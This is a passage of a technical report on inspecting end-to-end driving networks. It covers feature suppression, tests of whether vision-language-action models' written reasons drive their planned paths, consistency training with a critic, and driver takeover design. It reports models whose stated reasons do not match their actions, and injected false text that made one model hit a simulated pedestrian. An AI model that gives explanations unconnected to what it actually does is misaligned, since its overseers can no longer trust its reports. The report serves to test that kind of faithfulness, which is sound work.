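|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
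| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The safety gains are substantial, but progress fell by about 16%. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the repaired planner as more conservative. That may be a good tradeoff on many streets, but a car that hesitates while merging can cause other problems.

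The "before" column describes the planner with the autoencoder inserted, which had already lowered the overall score from 0.524. Compared with the untouched planner, the gain is 0.069. Inserting other autoencoders of the same type, with no features suppressed, produced scores from 0.418 to 0.552, so disturbing the activations can by itself move the score by a similar amount. Suppressing three randomly chosen features for comparison would help show how much of the gain came from choosing the right ones.

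Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effects on the scores and did not establish what the features represent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can change a planner through its features than that people understand those features.

### One inspection from fault to re-test

Suppose the planner in the car at the school bus releases the brake while the stop arm is still out. An engineer could investigate as follows. The numbers are invented.

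1. Reproduce the fault. The engineer replays the scene 20 times. The planned speed after two seconds is always between 3.8 and 4.2 metres per second, so a much larger change is unlikely to be noise.
2. Edit the scene. Folding the stop arm away barely changes the plan. Erasing a neighbouring car that has begun to move reduces the planned speed to 0.2 metres per second.
3. List the candidates. The engineer compares the features before and after erasing the neighbouring car and picks the 20 that changed most.
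4. Patch them. In the original scene, the engineer gives each feature in turn the value it had in the edited scene. Nineteen make little difference. Feature 212 reduces the planned speed to 0.5 metres per second.
5. Name the feature. Its most active scenes suggest "neighbouring vehicle pulling away". A colleague who cannot see the activations labels 200 new scenes. The description fits 90 of the 100 scenes in which the feature is active and 5 of the 100 in which it is not.
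6. Suppress it. Across 500 simulated encounters with school buses, illegal departures fall from 60 to 12. Suppressing randomly chosen features of similar strength leaves the number close to 60.
7. Re-test other driving. At 1,000 green lights, the car is slow to set off 90 times, compared with 20 before.

The inspection found a real cause, but suppressing feature 212 would be a poor permanent fix. It also helps the car move off with other traffic at green lights, and the 12 remaining departures suggest that something else can release the brake too. A better fix would be to add training examples in which neighbouring cars move while the stop arm is out, then repeat both tests on the retrained planner.

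If the developer does suppress a feature in cars on the road, even temporarily, that edit belongs in the inventory of changes.

### After the network is retrained

Feature 212 may not exist in the next version of the network, because retraining changes the activations. The old autoencoder may no longer fit them, and a new one will number its features differently.

Sparse autoencoders can extract different features from the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, only 30% of the features appeared in both. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear carry most of the useful signal. These proportions may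 not hold for driving networks, but the problem probably applies to them too.

To compare two versions, the developer can run both on the same set of scenes and match features that become active in the same places. The developer should train several autoencoders for each version, because if only 40% of features match between two autoencoders for the same network, a 38% match between the old and new networks is not evidence of a change. The developer should also repeat the patching for each matched feature that matters to safety, because a feature could be active in the same scenes but have a different effect on the path.

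This is a lot of work for a loop that often produces new versions. The edited scenes from the second step of the inspection are much easier to reuse because they do not depend on a particular set of features. A sensible routine is to run them on every version and re-examine the features when the results change.

### What the features leave out

An autoencoder can reconstruct almost all of a network's activity and still lose something important. Motzkus and Bernhard's chosen autoencoder explained 99.5% of the variance in the activations, but inserting it into the network lowered the planner's score.

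*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in robot arms. The autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance in one layer of a model called OpenVLA, but replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones cut the robot's success rate from 68% to zero, as small errors built up over successive actions. A different robot model kept a success rate above 95% in the same kind of test.

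Rare events are a particular concern because they have little effect on an autoencoder's average reconstruction error. If one scene in 1,000 contains a school bus's stop arm, the autoencoder could lose everything distinctive about those scenes and the average would barely change. In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, 125 of the 384 features were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, and the grouping analysis left them out because they were too rare for reliable correlations. A feature for stop arms might well be among those left out. The developer should therefore report separately how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations in school bus scenes.

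Engineers can also avoid throwing away the unexplained part when they edit a feature. Jin and colleagues add only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of features. Everything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in x. This makes the intervention cleaner, although it does not show what the unexplained part does.

### From an edited plan to a driving car

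Gagvani and colleagues tested their planner only in open loop, where the car never follows its edited plan. In real driving, a car that brakes gets a different view a moment later, which changes the features again. An edit that produces one good plan could therefore make the car stop and start repeatedly.

The robot experiments show how unpredictable the effects of steering a network can be. Jin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time during complete tasks. Switching off the features they had ranked as most important reduced OpenVLA's success rate by an average of 19 percentage points. In the other robot model, similar edits did almost nothing in the part that processes images and language, but often reduced success to nearly zero in the part that produces movements. There, a small change in edit strength could make a harmless edit disastrous. For now, developers should use steering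 to investigate faults in simulation, not to control cars in traffic.

Research planners are also easier to inspect than the networks in commercial cars. Gagvani and colleagues could study one list of 384 numbers because they designed the planner to pass everything through it. Alpamayo 1, which is closer to an industrial system, has 27 blocks for processing images, 36 layers for language and another 36 for producing a path. Panda and colleagues traced the effect of erased objects through all three parts and found that the last one amplified small differences. But they gave the model only one still image from the front camera and blanked the other cameras.

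Commercial fleets are harder to inspect because engineers have to examine the student network in the cars as well as its teacher, and outside assessors usually cannot see the weights of either. None of the studies described here tested a network from Wayve's or Tesla's cars. A regulator could ask for a demonstration on the version in use. The regulator would choose a known fault, the developer would trace it to a feature and suppress that feature, and the regulator would then choose the comparison features and the scenes for the re-test.

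## Test whether the system's stated reasons drive its actions

Tracing a fault to an internal feature takes skilled engineers, access to the network's weights and many repeated runs. Reading the reason that a vision-language-action model writes before it plans a path may be quicker, but the path does not necessarily depend on that reason. The model also receives the images and the car's recent motion, and it can plan from those without using the text. The same is true of any planner that has inputs besides a readable description.

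NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a training dataset in which each written reason is tied to a specific driving decision and includes only the factors that motivated it. This should make the model's stated reasons more relevant, but only an experiment can show whether its planned path depends on them.

### How to test a stated reason

The basic method is to change either the text or the scene, hold everything else fixed and compare the planned paths.

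| Test | Example at the school bus | Expected result if the reason matters |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | Leave the text empty | The path may change, although the images could still supply the same information |
| Reverse its meaning | "Stop arm folded, so go" | The path shifts towards setting off |
| Paraphrase it | "Wait, since the arm is out and children are getting on" | The path stays almost the same |
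| Remove the named object | Erase the stop arm from the images | The reason and the path both change |
| Compare the stated and planned manoeuvres | Check that "wait" comes with a stationary path | They match, although a match can have other causes |

The paraphrase is a control. A model may react to any unfamiliar wording, so the tester subtracts that reaction from the reaction to a change of meaning:

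effect of an edit = distance(edited path, original path) − distance(paraphrased path, original path)

If reversing the meaning moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and paraphrasing moves it by 0.3, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. The tester should also reinsert the model's own text unchanged, to check that the editing software itself doesn't move the path.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from NVIDIA, adds that the edited text has to remain plausible and that the tester should look for a change at the level the text describes. For example, a car can follow many exact paths and still "yield to the cyclist", so the tester should check whether it yields.

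It also helps to erase an object that should make no difference. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) separates objects that affect the car now from those that could soon and those that are merely visible. A parked van on the far side of the road is merely visible. If erasing it changes the car's path as much as erasing the stop arm does, the model is probably reacting to the edit itself.

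### Editing the reasons of four models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports most of these tests on AutoVLA, ORION and two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

They had a language model rewrite the stated decision to call for a different manoeuvre, negated it with a fixed template, or replaced it with a decision from another scene. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average change along the path in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each text edit.

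| Model and dataset | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision swapped | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

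Changing the meaning of the text had an effect of at most 0.639 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the same model's cameras. AutoVLA and ORION responded mostly to whether their usual text was present. Changing ORION's written decision moved its path no more than paraphrasing it did.

Testing only by deleting the stated reasons would have been badly misleading. In that test, AutoVLA appears to depend most on its reasons and Alpamayo-1.5 appears not to depend on them, yet Alpamayo-1.5 responded most when the meaning of the reasons was changed. This is probably because a correct reason mostly repeats what Alpamayo-1.5 can already get from the images, so deleting it has little effect, while a wrong reason can still change the path.

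A fifth is not necessarily a bad result. Blanking the cameras removes nearly everything the model needs, whereas a reversed sentence contradicts images that the model still receives. If the text wrongly says the stop arm is folded, people would want the model to follow the images. But the result means engineers should not treat the written reason as the main cause of the path.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the objects named in the models' reasons, such as a stopped truck, and ran the models again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing objects, which is encouraging, but the paths did not always follow the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from a nudge right to a nudge left while its path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

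### When the reason and the path agree by coincidence

A system's stated reason can match its path without influencing it, because the system may produce both from the same image. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber's autonomous vehicle lab, tested this in the CARLA simulator. ORION's speed agreed with its text 74–100% of the time, depending on the scene, and often agreed more than the Alpamayo models' speed did with theirs.

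They then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it while ORION drove on an empty road. The text shortened the planned distance by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text clearly affected the path, but its meaning contributed little to the effect.

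Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. When the text described a car ahead, though the road was empty, each plan covered about 0.4 metres less over the next two seconds. These changes accumulated as the car drove, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Manalu and colleagues measured one plan at a time, so the modest effect in their table could be much larger on the road.

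This influence can be dangerous. In the CARLA simulator, Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. It always stopped when it wrote its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. NVIDIA trained the model on real recordings, which differ from CARLA's images, so the text probably had more influence than it would on a real street.

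A developer therefore cannot simply maximize the text's influence on the car's path, because a mistake in the text could then cause a crash. But text with no influence is useless as an explanation. One compromise would be to let the text make the car more cautious while never letting it cancel a stop based on the images.

### Does the path go in the stated direction?

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether a model's path ended on the same side, left or right, as the move stated in its unaltered text. They judged the side by the path's last point, measured sideways from the direction the car initially faced.

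| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | Not reported |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |

The Alpamayo models' stated directions are no better than chance on this measure, but it misjudges small manoeuvres on bends. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the road curved right. Relative to its lane, however, the car moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

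A gentle bend is enough to cause this. Alpamayo-1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 96 metres at 15 metres per second. On a bend with a radius of 700 metres, staying in the lane moves the car sideways by about 96² ÷ (2 × 700), or 6.6 metres, so a half-metre nudge is hard to see. The tiny gap between the typical endpoints is weak evidence for the same reason. If bends scatter the endpoints by about 5 metres, the gap is uncertain by roughly a metre with 155 scenes.

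AutoVLA's high score could partly reflect the driving instructions it also receives, since an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn. The 7-metre gap suggests that many of its stated manoeuvres were turns, which are easy to detect from the endpoint. Although AutoVLA's path matched its text most often, swapping its stated decision on DriveLM moved the path by only about a centimetre more than paraphrasing did.

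A fairer test measures movement relative to the lane. Yu and colleagues had people compare 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons and paths with the road and traffic in view. They first rejected 50 reasons, mostly for describing something that was not there. Of the other 100, 74 matched their paths. This is much better than a coin toss, though the sample included easy cases such as keeping to a lane. About half of the 150 outputs had both a sound reason and a matching path.

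The mismatches are useful warnings, since seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Software given the car's position relative to the lane caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matches in its best configuration, which used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as judge. Several of the judges took seconds to return a result, so for now they are better suited to searching recorded drives than to stopping a car. NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, which needs its own tests.

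### Planning that survives without reasons

The experiments above edit the reasons of models that are already trained. *More Than Meets the Eye?* tested whether learning to write reasons helps a model plan. The researchers trained versions of the same models with and without written reasons, camera images, and text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route. They then scored three seconds of driving in simulation, where other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

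The main model scored 92.38 with everything included, 92.60 without reasons, and 92.54 without reasons or images. When the researchers kept the reasons and images but removed the text about motion and route, the score fell to 79.19. Their explanation, the reasoning–planning decoupling hypothesis, is that current training teaches these models to plan from their motion and route data, while the written reason is a by-product.

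Two further tests support it. Replacing the model's stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene barely changed its score. In every case the researchers inspected, reversing the sideways part of the car's recorded motion made the model reverse its manoeuvre, but the model still wrote a correct reason for the original one.

These results are strong for the models the researchers trained, but a planner can score well on a three-second test, as on the four-second NAVSIM test, largely from the car's current motion. The hypothesis also doesn't describe Alpamayo-1.5, which changes its path when the meaning of its text changes, so its reasons are more than a by-product.

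### Better driving without better reasons

If a learning loop rewards only the path, the written reason can stay wrong while the driving improves. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, a person judged whether the reasons given before and after training differed and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reason also improved. But the path often improved when the reason stayed the same, and sometimes when it got worse.

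Something similar happens in language models that solve reasoning problems. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, this dependence was lower on 19 of 40 tasks. Adding a reward for the reasoning increased the dependence without making the answers less accurate.

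The two Alpamayo models give mixed evidence. According to Manalu and colleagues, developers trained Alpamayo-R1 only on examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. Averaged over the three changes of decision, changing the decision affected the path about 7% as much as blanking the cameras did in R1, and about 17% as much in 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found effects three to five times weaker in R1 than in 1.5. But 1.5 followed its stated direction no more often than R1 did (46% compared with 49%).

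The unfair endpoint measure may explain part of this, since it could hide a real improvement in small manoeuvres. A path may also change when its text changes, yet not match what the text says. For example, a reversed sentence might make the car slow down without making it change sides.

Reinforcement learning may not fully explain the stronger response either. Manalu and colleagues treat it as the only difference between the models, but Nguyen and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. They add that its reinforcement learning rewarded agreement between text and action. A loop that rewards only good driving might not have the same effect.

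### Training for consistency with Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve the reasons directly. Their planner first writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision about speed and direction, and finally plans a path. A critic called Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of these links is consistent:

- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification
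- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

During reinforcement learning, the planner received this reward:

reward = −(path error) + sum of log(probability that each link is consistent) + reward for the correct format

The logarithm is zero when the critic gives a link a 100% probability of being consistent and about −2.3 when it gives a probability of 10%. The planner can therefore receive a large penalty for one bad link.

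Training used about 100,000 scenes, and the main test used about 20,000 German scenes held back from training.

| Training | Average path error (lower is better) | All links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.117 | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.169 | 43.4% |
| Reward from a general model comparing reasons with expert ones | 4.282 | 57.5% |
| Reward including Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4% |

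Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training for path accuracy alone, but its path error was about 4% larger. That seems a good trade-off for a developer who will use the reasons to find faults. Its consistency was only about 4 points higher than the general model's, and the general model matched descriptions to scenes better.

Google's Gemini graded the final test and also supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio on what counts as consistent, so the scores may partly reflect the planner learning what Gemini accepts. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges in 87–95% of cases, depending on the link. A second test graded by people would show how much of the gain remains.

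Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded consistently in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes compared with three, and neither result is good enough to rely on.

### Why consistency is not enough

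Foutter and colleagues define a strong kind of faithfulness in which information can reach the path only through the written steps:

scene → description → justification → decision → path

The paper proves that if a planner works this way and a perfect judge checks the links, every link will be consistent. An inconsistent link therefore shows that the planner is not faithful in this sense. The proof assumes that words keep their ordinary meanings, because a planner that always turned right after writing "left" would depend on its text and still fail the checks.

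The reverse does not hold. Suppose the car at the school bus waits only because the car beside it is waiting. It writes that the stop arm is out, that children may cross, and that it will therefore wait. Every link is consistent, and Pinocchio would give it a high score. But when the neighbouring car moves, this one moves too. Editing the scene would reveal this problem, which checking the links would miss.

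Once a developer rewards consistency between the system's text and its path, a high consistency score is also weaker evidence that the stated reasons drive the path, because the system may have learned to write text that fits the path. The developer should keep the editing tests out of training and repeat them on every new version. For a stopped school bus, the release record could include the effect of reversing the stated reason, the effect of erasing the stop arm, and the share of cases in which the text and path disagree.

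### When the reasoning is no longer written

Developers have a strong incentive to stop having models write out their reasons. *DriveFoundry* explains that longer reasons take longer because the model must perform another calculation for every piece of text. Many newer models use latent reasoning, which replaces some or all of the text with internal numbers. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that such methods are often 5 to 10 times faster than written reasoning.

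The speedup from latent reasoning can be smaller. Tang and colleagues cite a model called OneVL that took 4.46 seconds with latent reasoning and 6.58 seconds with written reasoning, and scored slightly higher with the latent version. Both times are longer than the 3.9 seconds the car needs to draw level with the school bus, which is why developers want to cut the time much further.

Words may also be poorly suited to planning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) found that written reasons tended to be generic and left out the exact positions and movements a planner needs. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can make planning worse in some situations.

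If a system reasoned in latent values instead of words, inspectors would lose the easiest tests because they could no longer read a reason, reverse its meaning or compare a stated manoeuvre with the planned one. They could still erase the stop arm and check whether the path changes. The model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* does not need a decoder to turn its latent reasoning into something people can read. The paper illustrates that reasoning with a version that received the correct latent values instead of predicting them.

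Some latent reasoning may be easier to inspect. *LaST-VLA* found that planning got worse when training left the latent values unsupervised, so its developers tied them to the scene's geometry and motion. Developers who want better planning therefore have a reason to give these values a physical meaning. An inspector could then check whether the values correctly represent the distance to a bus or the movement of a child.

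Tang and colleagues suggest that future systems may need a compact internal representation for control and a faithful external record for people. A developer could train a decoder to write that record from the latent values without slowing the car's planning. But the planner would never use this translation, so it could be fluent and still be wrong. An engineer could test the record by changing the latent values that the decoder translates as "stop arm out", as in the experiments on internal features, and checking that both the record and the planned path change.

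Some developers may instead offer a version that writes its reasons during inspection and uses latent reasoning on the road. The assessor should first run both versions on the same scenes. If their paths differ at school buses, the written reasons don't explain how the version used on the road drives there.

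## Design the override for a person in the vehicle

Some faults will reach the road however carefully a developer inspects a driving system, and if somebody is at the wheel, that person may have to catch them. Suppose the car at the school bus has Level 2 driver assistance and a supervising driver, and it begins to pull away while the stop arm is still out. As before, it starts 15 metres short of the bus and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, so it covers t² metres in t seconds. Braking to a stop at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 0.4t² metres. To stop before reaching the bus, the driver must start braking within about 3.3 seconds, since 1.4 × 3.3² is roughly 15.

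For the override to succeed, the brake pedal has to work whatever the driving system is doing, and the driver has to notice early enough that the car is moving when it shouldn't be. It also has to be clear afterwards whether the driver or the system is in control. Otherwise the driver may stop the car, lift a foot off the pedal and find the car pulling away again.

### Overrides and requested takeovers

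A driver who brakes because the car is doing something wrong starts an override. In a requested takeover, the system asks the person to drive, so it has to recognise its own faults and limits. If the system misreads the stop arm without detecting the mistake, only an override can help, and that relies on the person's attention.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system, shows how requests can fail. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, but its own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

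In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage. Any developer should be able to supply these figures, because each delay leaves the driver less time to respond. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second is 10 seconds from a stopped vehicle when dust begins to obscure the road. If the system takes 4 seconds to recognise the problem and 1 second to issue an alert, 5 seconds remain. A driver who then takes 2.7 seconds to respond has 69 metres left, and needs 64 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 metres per second squared.

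### How quickly people take over

The 2.7-second figure comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time is the time from a warning or visible hazard until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of conditions, and the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

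Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
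| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

A developer should not simply aim for the lowest average takeover time, because people with more time use some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. But holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the overall average, bringing it to about 4 seconds, which is too late at the school bus.

The average is also a poor guide to the people most likely to crash, because response times usually have a long tail of slow responses. Suppose, for illustration, they follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such data, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2. One driver in 100 would then take longer than 6.6 seconds, and about one in 2,000 longer than 10. The real tail may be worse, because the reported averages leave out participants who never responded. Nearly all the studies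 also used simulators, where nobody could get hurt.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3. It associates takeover requests with 64.7% shorter takeover times and head-up displays with 14.8% shorter times. It also finds faster takeovers in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found slower ones. Traffic might make people hurry or look around before acting. A developer is better off measuring takeover times in the actual car than choosing between these results.

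### How well people drive just afterwards

Takeover time ends when the person first uses the controls, so a driver who grabs the wheel within a second and swerves into the next lane still records a short time.

Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard. They did not analyse the quality of takeovers themselves. One earlier review they summarise judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another judged 10 seconds adequate. They caution that their own results cannot establish a safe warning time.

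A useful test therefore continues for perhaps 30 seconds after the takeover. It should record the hardest braking and steering, the shortest time to a possible collision, whether the car stayed in its lane, and, if it didn't, whether the driver checked the mirrors first. A warning design that produces slower responses but fewer lane departures than another may well be safer.

### What ten seconds can and cannot do

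At 30 metres a second, or 67 miles an hour, a car travels 81 metres during a 2.7-second response and 300 metres during a 10-second warning. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

When the system needs the driver, it issues what the regulation calls a transition demand and normally keeps driving. The process works as follows:

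1. The demand begins with a visual signal, plus a sound or a vibration.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warning becomes stronger and, if the car is moving, includes vibration or another physical cue.
3. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started.
4. Once stopped, the car stays where it is until a person acts, and the system cannot restart until somebody has switched the engine off and on again.

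If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the car may begin the stop immediately.

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must be able to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres in the 10 seconds, then about another 113 metres while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The demand must therefore begin at least 413 metres before the exit.

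A sudden obstacle leaves much less room. For a system with a top speed of 30 metres a second, the regulation requires sensors that detect objects about 106 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.5 seconds. Suppose a stationary vehicle comes into view at that distance. The car travels 81 metres before an average driver acts, which leaves 25 metres, but braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 90. The car would hit the vehicle at about 25 metres a second. A takeover request cannot prevent this collision, so the regulation requires the system itself to brake or steer when a collision is imminent.

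The driver can also override the system without waiting for a demand. The driver overrides its control of speed by braking harder than it does, and its control of direction by steering with enough force for long enough. However, the system may reduce or ignore an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre.

These exceptions make sense when a startled driver swerves towards a lorry, but they are dangerous if the car has detected a lorry that isn't there and the driver is steering around a real child. The car has to record every time it suppresses a driver's input, and an assessor should compare those records with video of what was actually there.

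The United Nations has a separate regulation for Level 2 systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt systems from the lane-keeping rules if they are already approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving, so the lane-keeping rules may apply to fewer cars in future.

### When the person stops watching

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel could have stopped the car by braking. According to the NTSB, the automated driving system had been controlling the car for about 19 minutes, on the second loop of an established route.

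The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 miles an hour.

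The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency if braking could only reduce the force of a crash, so it relied on the operator to act. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, says the car was then traveling at 40 miles an hour and the system alerted the operator a second later, which left her about 0.2 seconds to act.

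If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared after a 0.3-second delay, it would, by a rough estimate, have reached the woman at about 22 miles an hour. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, without fully replacing them.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles and rarely reviewed its recordings of the remaining one. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, added real-time monitoring of attention and made Volvo's safety functions available during automated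 driving.

The same problem occurs in cars that people own. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, an older Level 2 system, found 211 crashes in which the front of the car struck something although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how much it allowed them to leave to the car.

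Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles in December 2023 and changed their software. According to TTNews' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Tesla later reported 20 crashes in cars that had received the fix, which led NHTSA to question whether it worked. Without knowing how many miles those cars drove, we can't tell from the crash count whether it did.

Crashes in late 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to judge these systems. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes an October crash in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that it was active. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal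 crashes*, used federal filings to identify three more fatal crashes and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and if a report leaves out the warnings, readers cannot tell whether the driver had a fair chance to intervene.

### What driver monitoring should measure

Monitoring has to match the driver's job. At Level 2, the car has to track where the driver is looking, while at Level 3 it has to check that the driver is awake and within reach of the controls.

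Regulation 157 distinguishes between a driver's attentiveness and availability. To count a driver as available, the system needs two independent signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. If it stops detecting them, it issues a warning, followed by a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could be asleep for 55 seconds before the car starts its controlled stop. At 30 metres a second, the car would travel 1,650 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable only if the system can safely drive that far unsupervised, which a Level 2 system cannot guarantee.

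A driver can also look at the road without noticing what is on it. A camera can confirm that the driver's eyes are on a school bus, but the driver may be thinking about work. Researchers can test for this on a private track by introducing a small, harmless error, such as a slow drift towards the lane marking, and counting how many of the drivers rated as attentive by the monitor correct it.

Better information may help people decide when to watch more closely. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes track tests of Concept-Wrapper in which the display made a safety driver more cautious around a cyclist.

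### Knowing who is driving

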